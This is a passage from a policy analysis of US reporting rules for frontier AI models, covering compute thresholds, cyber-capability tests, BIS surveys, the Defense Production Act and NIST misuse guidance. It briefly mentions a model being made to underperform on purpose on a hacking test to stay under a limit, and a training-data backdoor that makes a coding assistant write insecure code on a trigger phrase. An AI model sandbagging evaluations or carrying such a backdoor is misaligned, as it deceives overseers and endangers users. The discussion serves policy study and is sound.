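Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about a fifth of the threshold, and that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3 is in the "weak" column based on its age, not a test, because it came out 14 months before the models that made the largest jumps in cyber ability. Placing Mythos Preview above the threshold also involves some inference. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from a year earlier, was 1.5 × 10^26, and the compute used for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year.

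There is better evidence on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, a test that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the points, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

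Training GLM-5.2 almost certainly took fewer operations than the threshold of 10^26. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for an earlier model in the series, lists 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active. A model of that design would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so GLM-5.2 would have to be very different from GLM-5 to do so.

The threshold classifies Mythos Preview and GPT-4 correctly. For Grok-3, it would require a report that turns out to be unnecessary, which creates some paperwork for the company. Missing GLM-5.2 is the serious error, because the government would not be told about a model that can write exploits. The reporting duty could not in practice be enforced against its developer, Z.ai, which is a Chinese company, but an American company could build a similar model.

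### The case for counting compute

One advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, using the planned design and the amount of data. Companies already do this to book and budget for chips. The government can therefore learn about a model early enough to ask how its developer will protect the weights from theft.

Compute is also hard to hide or manipulate. A developer could stay under a limit on a hacking test by making the model do badly on purpose, but cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a worse model. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company supplying the chips can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

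The cost of training at the threshold limits who has to comply. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips, and 10^25 about $7 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments. Even at the optimistic rental price they used, a student or a small startup would not cross the threshold by accident. They also noted that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually reaches smaller companies.

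Compute does not measure danger directly. More training compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, which usually makes it more capable, and more capable models are usually more dangerous. Each of these relationships is loose, especially the last, because the danger also depends on how many attackers want to use the model and how well their targets defend themselves. Heim and Koessler called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They wanted governments to use it only to decide which models to examine first, and to base required safety measures on tests of the models themselves. The 2023 order used compute sensibly by that standard, since crossing the threshold led to a report and did not stop a company from releasing a model.

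### The case against

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds would fail. A later paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Heim and Koessler replied that she raised relevant problems but paid too little attention to what a threshold is for. Some errors that would be unacceptable if a threshold banned models are acceptable if it only sends them for testing.

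That reply works well for harmless models above the compute threshold, because testing will clear them, but much less well for dangerous models below it, which nobody tests. A model can become good at hacking without much training compute in at least four ways.

The first is better algorithms and data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a new DeepSeek model matched V4-Pro while using at most 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. If the two models trained on similar amounts of data, the newer one needed at most about a third of the training compute. DeepSeek ran the comparison itself, using general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding rather than tests of hacking. Heim and Koessler had expected this kind of progress and thought regulators could lower the threshold as it happened. They also saw reasons to raise it, for example if testing showed that models just above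 it were harmless, so an agency could spend a long time arguing over which change to make.

Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a more direct route. VulnLLM-R was trained this way, and its total does not include the operations that trained the larger models. One answer is that someone must first train the large model and would have to report it. Another is to count the compute used to generate the training text, as the European Union's AI Act proposes. But generating text takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token, so V4-Pro could write a trillion tokens of training text with about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold.

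Reinforcement learning may matter most for hacking. A model attempts a task many times, and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. This suits tasks with a clear result, such as writing an exploit, which either works or doesn't. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared open models with Anthropic's Opus at finding software flaws. Only GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as GLM-5 and differs only in its later training. Iozzo concluded that this later training mattered more than the model's design.

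The order did not make clear whether operations spent on later training counted toward 10^26. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding them because in 2024 they usually made up about 1 percent of the total, and because outside companies retrain the same model repeatedly. Yet they cited estimates that improvements made after initial training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10^26. They proposed setting the threshold lower than seems necessary, as a safety margin.

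The last route is inference-time compute, the computing power used to run a model after training. A model solves more problems if it can run for longer or make a thousand attempts at each one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it. Inference-time compute is awkward to add to the total because it depends on what each user does with the model, which the developer cannot know in advance. The paper tentatively suggests adding a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26.

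The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes a simulated company network with about 20 machines, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours, and it gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Using all of those tokens with V4-Pro takes about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the training threshold, and costs $1.19.

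The same test shows why extra computing power when running a model is not a complete substitute for training. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled with tokens left. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes the same kind of limit, suggesting that a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing power.

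### What the 2026 tests add to the dispute

Heim and Koessler predicted that cheap improvements would make all models better without letting small ones overtake those trained with far more compute. The results so far mostly support this. On UK AISI's tests, the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a gap in cyber ability of 6 to 7 months, with a newer model, GLM-5.3, as the best open-weight model. This evidence is indirect, because closed models are not always trained with more compute, but it does not suggest that the most dangerous model for hacking will be a small one.

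A model doesn't have to be the most capable to be dangerous, though. If it can hack well enough to bring down a hospital's network, it can still do so after better models appear, at least until the hospital improves its defenses. The cyber clause described a fixed level of danger, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level keeps falling. Compute thresholds are therefore poor at finding every model above that level, although they are fairly good at finding the most capable models of the moment.

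Even ranking models by training compute does not reliably show which is better at a particular skill. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice as many as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

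Defenders of thresholds have mostly conceded these points and argued that the alternatives are worse. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says thresholds are popular mainly because they make it easy to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, "albeit imperfectly". The sensible fix is to keep the threshold but allow exceptions. The EU's law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but its developer can try to show otherwise, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. The 2023 order allowed for something similar. Section 4.2(b) did not limit the technical conditions to compute, so the Secretary could have added a hacking test for models below 10^26 operations.

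### How many models crossed the line

According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by July 2024, nine months after Biden signed the order. By Epoch's estimates, no publicly released model crossed this general threshold while the order was in force. The first to do so was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty also covered planned and ongoing training, so companies could still have had something to report.

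The number of models above the threshold was expected to rise quickly after that. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted two public models above 10^26 operations in April 2025. To forecast future totals, they projected the world's supply of AI computing power and divided it among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method but started from spending on the largest training runs.

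| Date | Kumar and Manning, middle forecast | Epoch AI, middle forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 24 (likely range 12 to 38) | about 30 (range of scenarios 10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | 81 (likely range 45 to 148) | not given |
| Start of 2030 | not given | over 200 |

These are forecasts, and they are difficult to check. Developers can easily measure their own training compute, but many no longer publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate it. When Epoch AI has to infer a model's compute from its test scores, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the reporting threshold. Epoch thought Claude Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so outsiders could not be sure whether it would have been reportable.

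BIS could manage dozens of reports a year, but most would concern models that are no longer remarkable. Kumar and Manning therefore considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. With the largest known run at 5 × 10^26, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise as companies built bigger models. This would keep the workload steady and suit a government that wants early warning of new abilities. For cyber risk, it has the flaw already described, because models would fall below the threshold while they could still do harm.

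### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A second trigger in the order referred directly to cyber activity. Section 4.2(c) required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their computers to train large AI models that might be useful for malicious cyber activity. These companies sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning they rent out processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

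This duty rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), while the developers' reports relied on the Defense Production Act. IEEPA, a 1977 law, lets the president regulate many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. President Obama had declared one over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015, in Executive Order 13694. Biden found that this emergency required further steps and, in section 4.2(e), gave the Secretary of Commerce his IEEPA powers to carry them out. The duty therefore applied only to foreign customers, and not to Americans who rented the same machines to train the same model.

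Until the Secretary set other conditions, a model met the cloud test if it needed more than 10^26 operations and its developer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 test. Either threshold alone was enough to require a report from developers. The interim cloud test was therefore narrower than the reporting test, although its description of the danger was much broader.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024. The proposal combined the AI reports with a plan, from an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. It defined the models of concern as those that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity" and that met certain technical conditions. Its examples differ considerably from the cyber clause.

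| Ability | Named in the cloud proposal | Covered by the cyber clause |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | Yes | Only together with exploitation |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Not named | Only together with discovery |
| Social engineering, such as phishing | Yes | No |
| Denial of service (flooding a site until it fails) | Yes | Only if it exploits a flaw |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the data an AI system learns from) | Yes | Probably not |
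| Choosing and ranking targets | Yes | Not by itself |
| Disinformation | Yes | No |
| Remote control of machines already broken into | Yes | Not by itself |

The list was not exhaustive, so leaving out exploitation probably made no difference. But the verb "aid" made the proposal much broader than the cyber clause, which required automation and a "powerful" operation. A model that helps a scammer polish an email to a cinema's manager aids a cyberattack. The proposal also brought back disinformation, which section 3(k) had left out.

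Almost any large language model can write a persuasive email, so the list by itself would exclude very few of them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture transactions involving "all sufficiently large AI models". The Secretary was to publish the technical conditions for counting a model as large later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested that these might include a limit on pre-training compute. Although the rule described cyber abilities in more detail than the order did, it too would probably have depended on a compute threshold in practice.

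Computing power was a practical stand-in because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but usually cannot see what the customer's model can do. Under the proposal, the company would have to report a covered transaction when it had "knowledge" of one, which included being aware of a high probability, and it could not avoid this duty by deliberately not looking. Nixon Peabody (2024), another law firm, noted that the report would be due within 15 days. The company would also have to cut off any foreign reseller of its services that failed to pass on the same information. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not count as American providers, so customers could rent from them instead.

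The interim threshold was a poor match for the danger the rule described. A foreign criminal would be unlikely to spend $70 million on computing to write phishing emails or look for software flaws when retraining an existing open model costs far less. The customers most likely to cross 10^26 operations were large foreign AI companies and perhaps governments. Even some of these would have stayed below the threshold, since DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro entirely on rented American machines with well under 10^26 operations.

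The proposed definition of training might have dealt with part of this problem, because it covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which includes retraining a model that someone else built. If the Secretary's conditions had depended on the model's size rather than the customer's share of the computing, a cloud company might have had to report a foreign customer who spent a few hundred dollars teaching a large open model to hack. That rule would have come much closer to the actual threat, but cloud companies would have had to know which model each small customer was running.

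## What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) of the 2023 order applied to any company above the computing threshold for models, including one "demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring these companies to provide information "on an ongoing basis" about their training plans, model weights and red-team results.

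Companies had to describe any current or planned work on training dual-use foundation models and how they protected that training against "sophisticated threats". The concern was that an intruder might tamper with it, for example by altering a coding assistant's training data so that the assistant wrote insecure software whenever a certain phrase appeared. The developer might never notice. Because companies had to report planned work, officials could learn about a model months before anyone could test its hacking skills.

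Companies had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital security protected them. Ownership and possession can differ, for example when a developer's model runs on a cloud company's machines. The order set no minimum standard for security.

Companies had to report how any finished model performed in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on NIST's guidance. They also had to describe their safety measures, including any "mitigations to improve performance on these red-team tests". That wording is confusing for a cyber test, because a model that scores higher at writing exploits is more dangerous. "Improve" must mean making the model harder to misuse, perhaps by training it to refuse. Companies therefore had to report safeguards, even though these did not affect whether a model was covered under section 3(k).

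Section 4.2(a)(ii) separately required individuals and organizations with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, even if they did not develop AI. A company that only rented out chips had to report this information but nothing about cyber tests.

### A duty to report, but not to test

The 2023 order required companies only to hand over the results of tests they had already run on a model's hacking ability. Under section 4.2(a), they had to provide "information, reports, or records". The section did not require any tests, set a passing score or let an official delay a release.

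Section 4.2(a) did not require AI systems to meet a safety bar before release, though that may have been Biden's aim. Supporters and critics of the order were both unclear about this. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said in January 2024 that the government wanted to know AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar", according to SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Will Need to Start Reporting Their Safety Tests*.

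Critics tended to read a duty to test into the reporting requirements. *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024) quotes a letter in which 20 state attorneys general wrote that companies had "to conduct various tests based on federal regulations". A Mercatus Center paper likewise described section 4.2 as imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further at a House hearing in March 2024, saying that developers must "submit to government-run red teaming" (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

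The attorneys general's mistake is understandable, because the order refers to testing "based on guidance developed by NIST", which could suggest that every developer was expected to run the tests NIST described. But section 4.1 described NIST's guidelines as a way to "enable" developers to conduct red-teaming, and companies follow NIST's guidance by choice. If the president had wanted compulsory tests, he would probably have required them explicitly. Huddleston's version has even less support. The government did test some models before their release, but under agreements that two developers had signed with AISI, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

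Declining to test would not have violated the order, but companies did face some pressure to test. The largest developers had promised the White House in July 2023 to red-team their models for cyber capabilities. A company that reported a record-sized model and no cyber results could also expect officials to ask why.

### The interim rule on cyber tests

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring the reports, but NIST had 270 days to write the guidance that the red-team results were supposed to be based on. Until NIST developed that guidance, an interim rule required companies to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects. The cyber subject was "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits".

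The interim rule was broader than the cyber clause because it did not require the operations to be "powerful", the process to be automated, or the targets to be numerous. A company had to report even one trivial flaw that a model found in a practice program during a red-team test. It also had to report failures, since the rule covered "any" testing and set no minimum score. This was sensible, because officials would get more warning from a series of weak results that slowly improve than from a single strong one.

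It was less clear which tests a company had to report. A contractor hired to attack a model is presumably testing for the company, but a university laboratory that buys access and runs its own tests is not. Section 3(d) defined red-teaming as an effort to find flaws in an AI system, so a company that gave its model hacking puzzles to advertise the model's programming skill could have argued that it was not looking for flaws. Officials would probably have found this unconvincing, because the results would reveal the same ability whatever the test's purpose.

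Different companies' results would have been difficult to compare. SecurityWeek reported that companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. One company might let its model run programs and attempt each task a hundred times, while another might allow a single attempt without tools. The interim rule required both companies to report their results but did not specifically require them to explain how they had obtained those results.

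It is also unclear when the interim rule would have ended. AISI published draft guidance in July 2024, but the order did not specify whether a draft was enough to end the rule. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed permanent reporting rules that September, it repeated the four interim subjects almost word for word, so it evidently still wanted those results.

### What different developers would have owed

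An American company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in early 2024 would have had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected those weights. What it had to report about offensive cyber capability would have depended on which tests it had run.

| Cyber tests so far | Cyber information owed | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong results: the model writes working exploits for several widely used programs | The results and any related safety measures | None |
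| Weak results: the model fails nearly every task | The results and any related safety measures | None |
| No tests | No results to report | None |

Companies that learned more about their models' dangers would have had more to disclose, which could have discouraged testing, and a cautious lawyer might even have advised against it. This disincentive was probably modest, because the results would be confidential and section 4.2(a) attached no penalty to a bad one. Companies would have worried more about what the government might do later, once it knew that a model could break into other people's systems.

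Weak results would have been hard to interpret. If a model solved two tasks out of 40, an official who saw only the score would not have known whether the model was bad at hacking or its testers had made little effort to get the best out of it.

The company that ran no tests is the most troubling case, because its model could be the most capable of the three at hacking. Officials would know that the model existed and how much computing power had gone into it, but not what it could do. Making testing compulsory could have addressed this, but it would have been harder to justify legally, since the Biden administration was relying on a power to collect information.

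### The survey of January 2024

In late January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Stanford University's Hoover Institution that her department was using the Defense Production Act "to do a survey". Companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share their safety data, according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. The law firm Akin Gump expected the answers to cover some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies (*White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government*, 2024).

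BIS issued the survey on January 26, two days before the order's deadline, according to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2024). It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. On January 29, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that these companies "now must share this information".

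The survey was mandatory under *15 CFR Part 702*, rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security already used for other industries. Recipients must answer completely. They can't give summaries if the bureau asked for specifics, or withhold information because of a private nondisclosure agreement. If a company refuses, the bureau can issue a subpoena, and the government can then ask a federal court to enforce it. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. For a company that spends $70 million on a training run, the fine would be a weaker deterrent than the possibility of prison for its executives.

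The public knows little about what companies reported. At the end of October 2024, the Department of Commerce announced that companies had notified it of red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. It did not name the companies, say how many there were, or mention whether any of the results concerned hacking. Confidentiality partly explains this, although giving the number of companies would not have revealed any company's secrets.

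The department's account is hard to reconcile with BIS's estimates from the month before, that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters and that the model threshold was higher than all or virtually all models in use. If those estimates were right, companies had few finished models above the threshold to report red-team results for. They may have reported on smaller models or on ones they had not released. The survey went to companies identified as potential developers, so it may have collected more than the thresholds required.

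The Bureau of Industry and Security later called the exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). It wanted a regular reporting schedule so that it could get information on an ongoing basis, as the order required.

### The rule proposed in September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, on September 11, 2024, and invited comments until October 11. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the existing survey rules. It would have covered American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and anyone located in the United States.

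Each quarter, these people and companies would have to email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that they had under way or planned within six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the order's three subjects. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. Once a company had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

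A company planning to start a large training run on September 1 would have to report it in its April 15 notice, which covered plans up to October 15. That notice could not include cyber results, because the model would not exist yet. If the company finished the model in early December, then tested and released it that month, its next notice would not be due until January 15. Even if the bureau sent questions that day, the company could wait until February 14 to answer them. The public could have been using the model for two months before officials saw its cyber results. Buchanan had wanted the government to know before release that systems were safe, but the proposed schedule did not ensure this.

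The proposal raised the network-speed criterion for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data center. A company could therefore no longer avoid reporting a cluster by splitting its chips between two buildings if the link between them was fast enough. The proposal also specified that the 10^20 figure meant speed "without sparsity", because chip makers often advertise a higher speed that assumes a chip can skip zeros.

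The proposal clarified what counted as training, which the order had left vague. Its definition covered "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", with reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. Operations used in later training would therefore have counted, though the proposal did not specify whether to add up separate runs on the same model. How later training is counted matters for hacking skills, which a model may gain mainly in those stages.

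The proposed text also no longer tied red-team results to NIST's guidance, so the bureau could have asked about any relevant test. It added a fourth subject, "other information" about the safety and reliability of models or risks to national security. The bureau said this subject came from the order, but the order does not contain it. Officials could then have asked a company how it ran its cyber tests or why it had run none, though the proposal still did not require anyone to conduct a test.

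The bureau proposed no new penalties. The existing penalties in Part 702 are for failing to answer a request, so they would have applied to a company that ignored the bureau's questions. They would have applied less clearly to the quarterly notice, which a company had to send without receiving a request.

The information would have been confidential under the existing survey rules, which forbid its release unless a senior official decides that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defense. Anyone who willfully discloses it without that decision faces the same maximum penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. These rules do nothing to stop foreign hackers. At the March 2024 hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chair, Nancy Mace, pointed out that someone had hacked Raimondo's email account the year before. She also cited the Brookings scholar John Villasenor's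 warning that the reports could give an adversary a "target list" of American AI infrastructure. The worry was reasonable, and cyber results made it more serious because a detailed red-team report might include working exploits. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it.

The paperwork was a smaller problem. The bureau expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, which for 15 companies would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. In ITPro's *The US government wants big tech to prove how secure its AI*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said reporting shouldn't be a "challenge", since companies ought to be considering these risks already.

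Other responses concerned the design of the reporting rule. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, recommended in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* a voluntary channel through which individual employees and outsiders could report to the bureau. This would have helped when a company tested its model badly or not at all, because its engineers might know that the model was better at hacking than the official report suggested.

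The rule never became final. In late October 2024, the Department of Commerce still described it as a proposal, and less than three months later Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out. A final rule would have added section 702.7 to the Code of Federal Regulations, but on July 20, 2026, eCFR's *Title 15*, part of the government's continuously updated online version of the Code, showed Part 702 ending at section 702.6.

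### The legal argument

Since Biden needed a statute to make private companies report, the duty depended on the only one that section 4.2(a) names, the Defense Production Act. BIS set out most of the argument for relying on it when it proposed the September rule. The argument needs four premises:

1. The Defense Production Act lets the government survey the industrial base.
2. Companies that develop frontier models belong to that base.
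3. The results of tests for dangerous capabilities bear on the national defense.
4. Collecting this information is not the same as regulating the companies.

The survey power is well established. Section 705 of the Act authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order, and the department passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security. A 2015 rule from the bureau set out procedures for these surveys, including confidentiality and the penalties for refusing to answer.

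Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, agreed in his testimony that section 705 was the most relevant provision, but objected that the order did not cite it specifically. He also argued that the Act is an emergency law and that there was no emergency. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican working on AI legislation with the Democratic majority leader, said the same in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024): "There's not a national emergency" on AI. Mace added that a reporting duty based on an emergency would have no logical end, because AI is not going away.

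This objection might succeed against an attempt to commandeer factories, but it is weak against a survey. The passage on industry studies does not mention an emergency, and the government needs to know what its suppliers can do before a crisis begins. Pointing out that presidents often use the Act is a less convincing reply. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted that Trump had invoked it during the COVID-19 pandemic to restrict medical exports and get companies to make more of the needed supplies, but those actions used other powers in the Act and responded to an obvious emergency.

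BIS argued that AI developers belong to the industrial base by pointing to products that already used AI. Makers of aircraft and tanks used it to improve accuracy, makers of satellites and radar used it to remove noise from signals, and security companies used it to detect attacks faster. BIS said dual-use foundation models "could" make all these products better. Most of its examples were specialized systems, so it was partly relying on a prediction about foundation models. Chilson complained that some of the companies might have no contract with the government. But one of the main reasons to conduct such a survey is to identify other potential suppliers, and a survey limited to existing contractors could not do that.

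The premise about dangerous capabilities is harder to defend. Chilson argued that the Act addresses one threat, a loss of "the ability of the domestic industrial base to supply materials and services". If criminals use a model to rob banks, they endanger the public without making it harder for the army to buy tanks. The bureau replied that the government had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who use such models, and that test results would help it decide whether to invest in countermeasures. The Act's definition of national defense also covers homeland security and "any directly related activity", so it is broad enough to include many kinds of cyberattack.

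The case is stronger for cyber than for the other subjects in the interim rule. A defense contractor might want to buy a model that finds flaws in software and use it to secure its own products, so a cyber test measures a useful ability as well as a dangerous one. The test can also show how exposed the contractor would be if an enemy had the same model. The results are therefore relevant to what industry can supply, even on Chilson's narrow reading of the Act. That argument is much harder to make about a model's ability to help a terrorist produce a virus.

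The political dispute was mostly about whether the government was only collecting information. The attorneys general, led by Utah's Sean Reyes, wrote that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Reyes also accused the administration of bypassing Congress. At the hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that the order turned a law meant to encourage production into one that would curtail innovation. Mace called the arrangement "gatekeeping" and appeared to think it illegal.

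"Gatekeeping" is the wrong word for the reporting system because it gave nobody the power to block a model's release. A company could report an alarming cyber result and release the model the next day. Compulsory reports can still influence behavior, however. Thierer worried that officials might use test data to meddle with speech or intimidate people. Chilson worried that users would avoid saying things with AI tools that officials might dislike. Buchanan's remark about a safety bar made informal pressure on companies more plausible, as did the bureau's explanation that the information would help it determine whether action was needed to ensure "adequate safeguards". The bureau would have needed some other legal authority to demand changes to a model based on the reports.

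Some objections were about priorities. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden had used the Act for AI reports but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). His choices may have been inconsistent, but that doesn't affect whether the reports were lawful.

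Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness at the hearing who defended the order, said the administration had used the Act because Congress had not legislated on AI. But a president gains no statutory power when Congress fails to pass a law. Under the test from the 1952 steel case, the reporting duty had a strong legal basis if section 705 covered it, because Congress would have authorized it. Otherwise, Biden would have had to rely on his own constitutional powers while Congress was still debating AI policy. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order.

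## How NIST's drafts treated cyber misuse

The cyber clause gave no baseline for judging whether a model offered anything beyond free hacking tools, and no way to measure how well a model could hack. AISI, the safety institute inside NIST, tried to provide both with *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). It published the first draft in July 2024. The second draft, published in January 2025, was much longer and included a 12-page appendix on cyber misuse.

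Section 4.1(a)(ii) of the 2023 order told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to enable developers to conduct AI red-teaming tests, except for AI used in national security systems. The guidelines also had to cover "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of dual-use foundation models. AISI wrote its drafts about that wider task, and only one of the 20 practices in the second draft is mainly about red-teaming a model. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the first draft came out on July 26, 270 days after the order, as one of five products the Commerce Department announced.

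No company had to follow either draft. AISI added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence of the second draft and invited organizations to meet its objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate" to the risk. For a company whose next model might be good at hacking, the seven objectives come to this:

1. Identify potential misuse: before training, work out who might attack what with the model, using evidence from similar models already in use.
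2. Plan: decide which safeguards each expected ability would call for.
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary: keep outside thieves and dishonest employees away from the weights.
4. Measure: test the model's hacking ability, and have a red team try to get past the safeguards.
5. Mitigate before deployment: add safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and change or delay the release if it is too high.
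6. Monitor and respond: look for attackers among the users, and protect outside researchers who report problems in good faith.
7. Disclose: publish the test methods and results, and share reports of misuse.

Both drafts define their scope by a model's performance at dangerous tasks, and neither scope statement mentions the order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters. The omission looks like a shortcut rather than a decision to cover small models. The second draft repeats the order's full definition, including the parameter minimum, in a footnote and in the glossary, and another footnote gives smaller, specialized models as an example of what the document leaves out. The glossary definition excludes a seven-billion-parameter model that finds software flaws, such as VulnLLM-R, though the scope statement alone could be read to cover it.

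### What changed between the drafts

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. AISI expanded the document in response, and also softened it in several places.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with attackers' existing tools | One recommendation, without the term "marginal risk" | Marginal risk is part of the scope statement |
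| Cyber guidance | General references | Appendix E |
| Test methods | General recommendations | The same, plus a catalog of methods in Appendix C |
| Unacceptable risk | The company sets a threshold for each threat | The company considers its "risk tolerances" |
| Release of a model that is too risky | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
| Development of a model that is too risky | May be right not to develop it at all | May be right to delay it |
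| Red teams | Outside experts independent of the developer | Independence is one factor among several |
| Other companies and groups | A paragraph | A section on eight groups, from cloud companies to the public |

NIST listed the additions in its announcement but did not mention the softer wording. The changes on cancellation and independence matter most for a model that is dangerously good at hacking, because they affect what happens when test results are bad and who learns of them.

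### Marginal risk

The second draft applies to "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces", which AISI calls the marginal risk. A model that can only run the ready-made exploits in Metasploit, a free attack toolkit, adds almost nothing to what attackers can already do. An official could have counted that ability under the cyber clause, but a developer following AISI's approach leaves it out.

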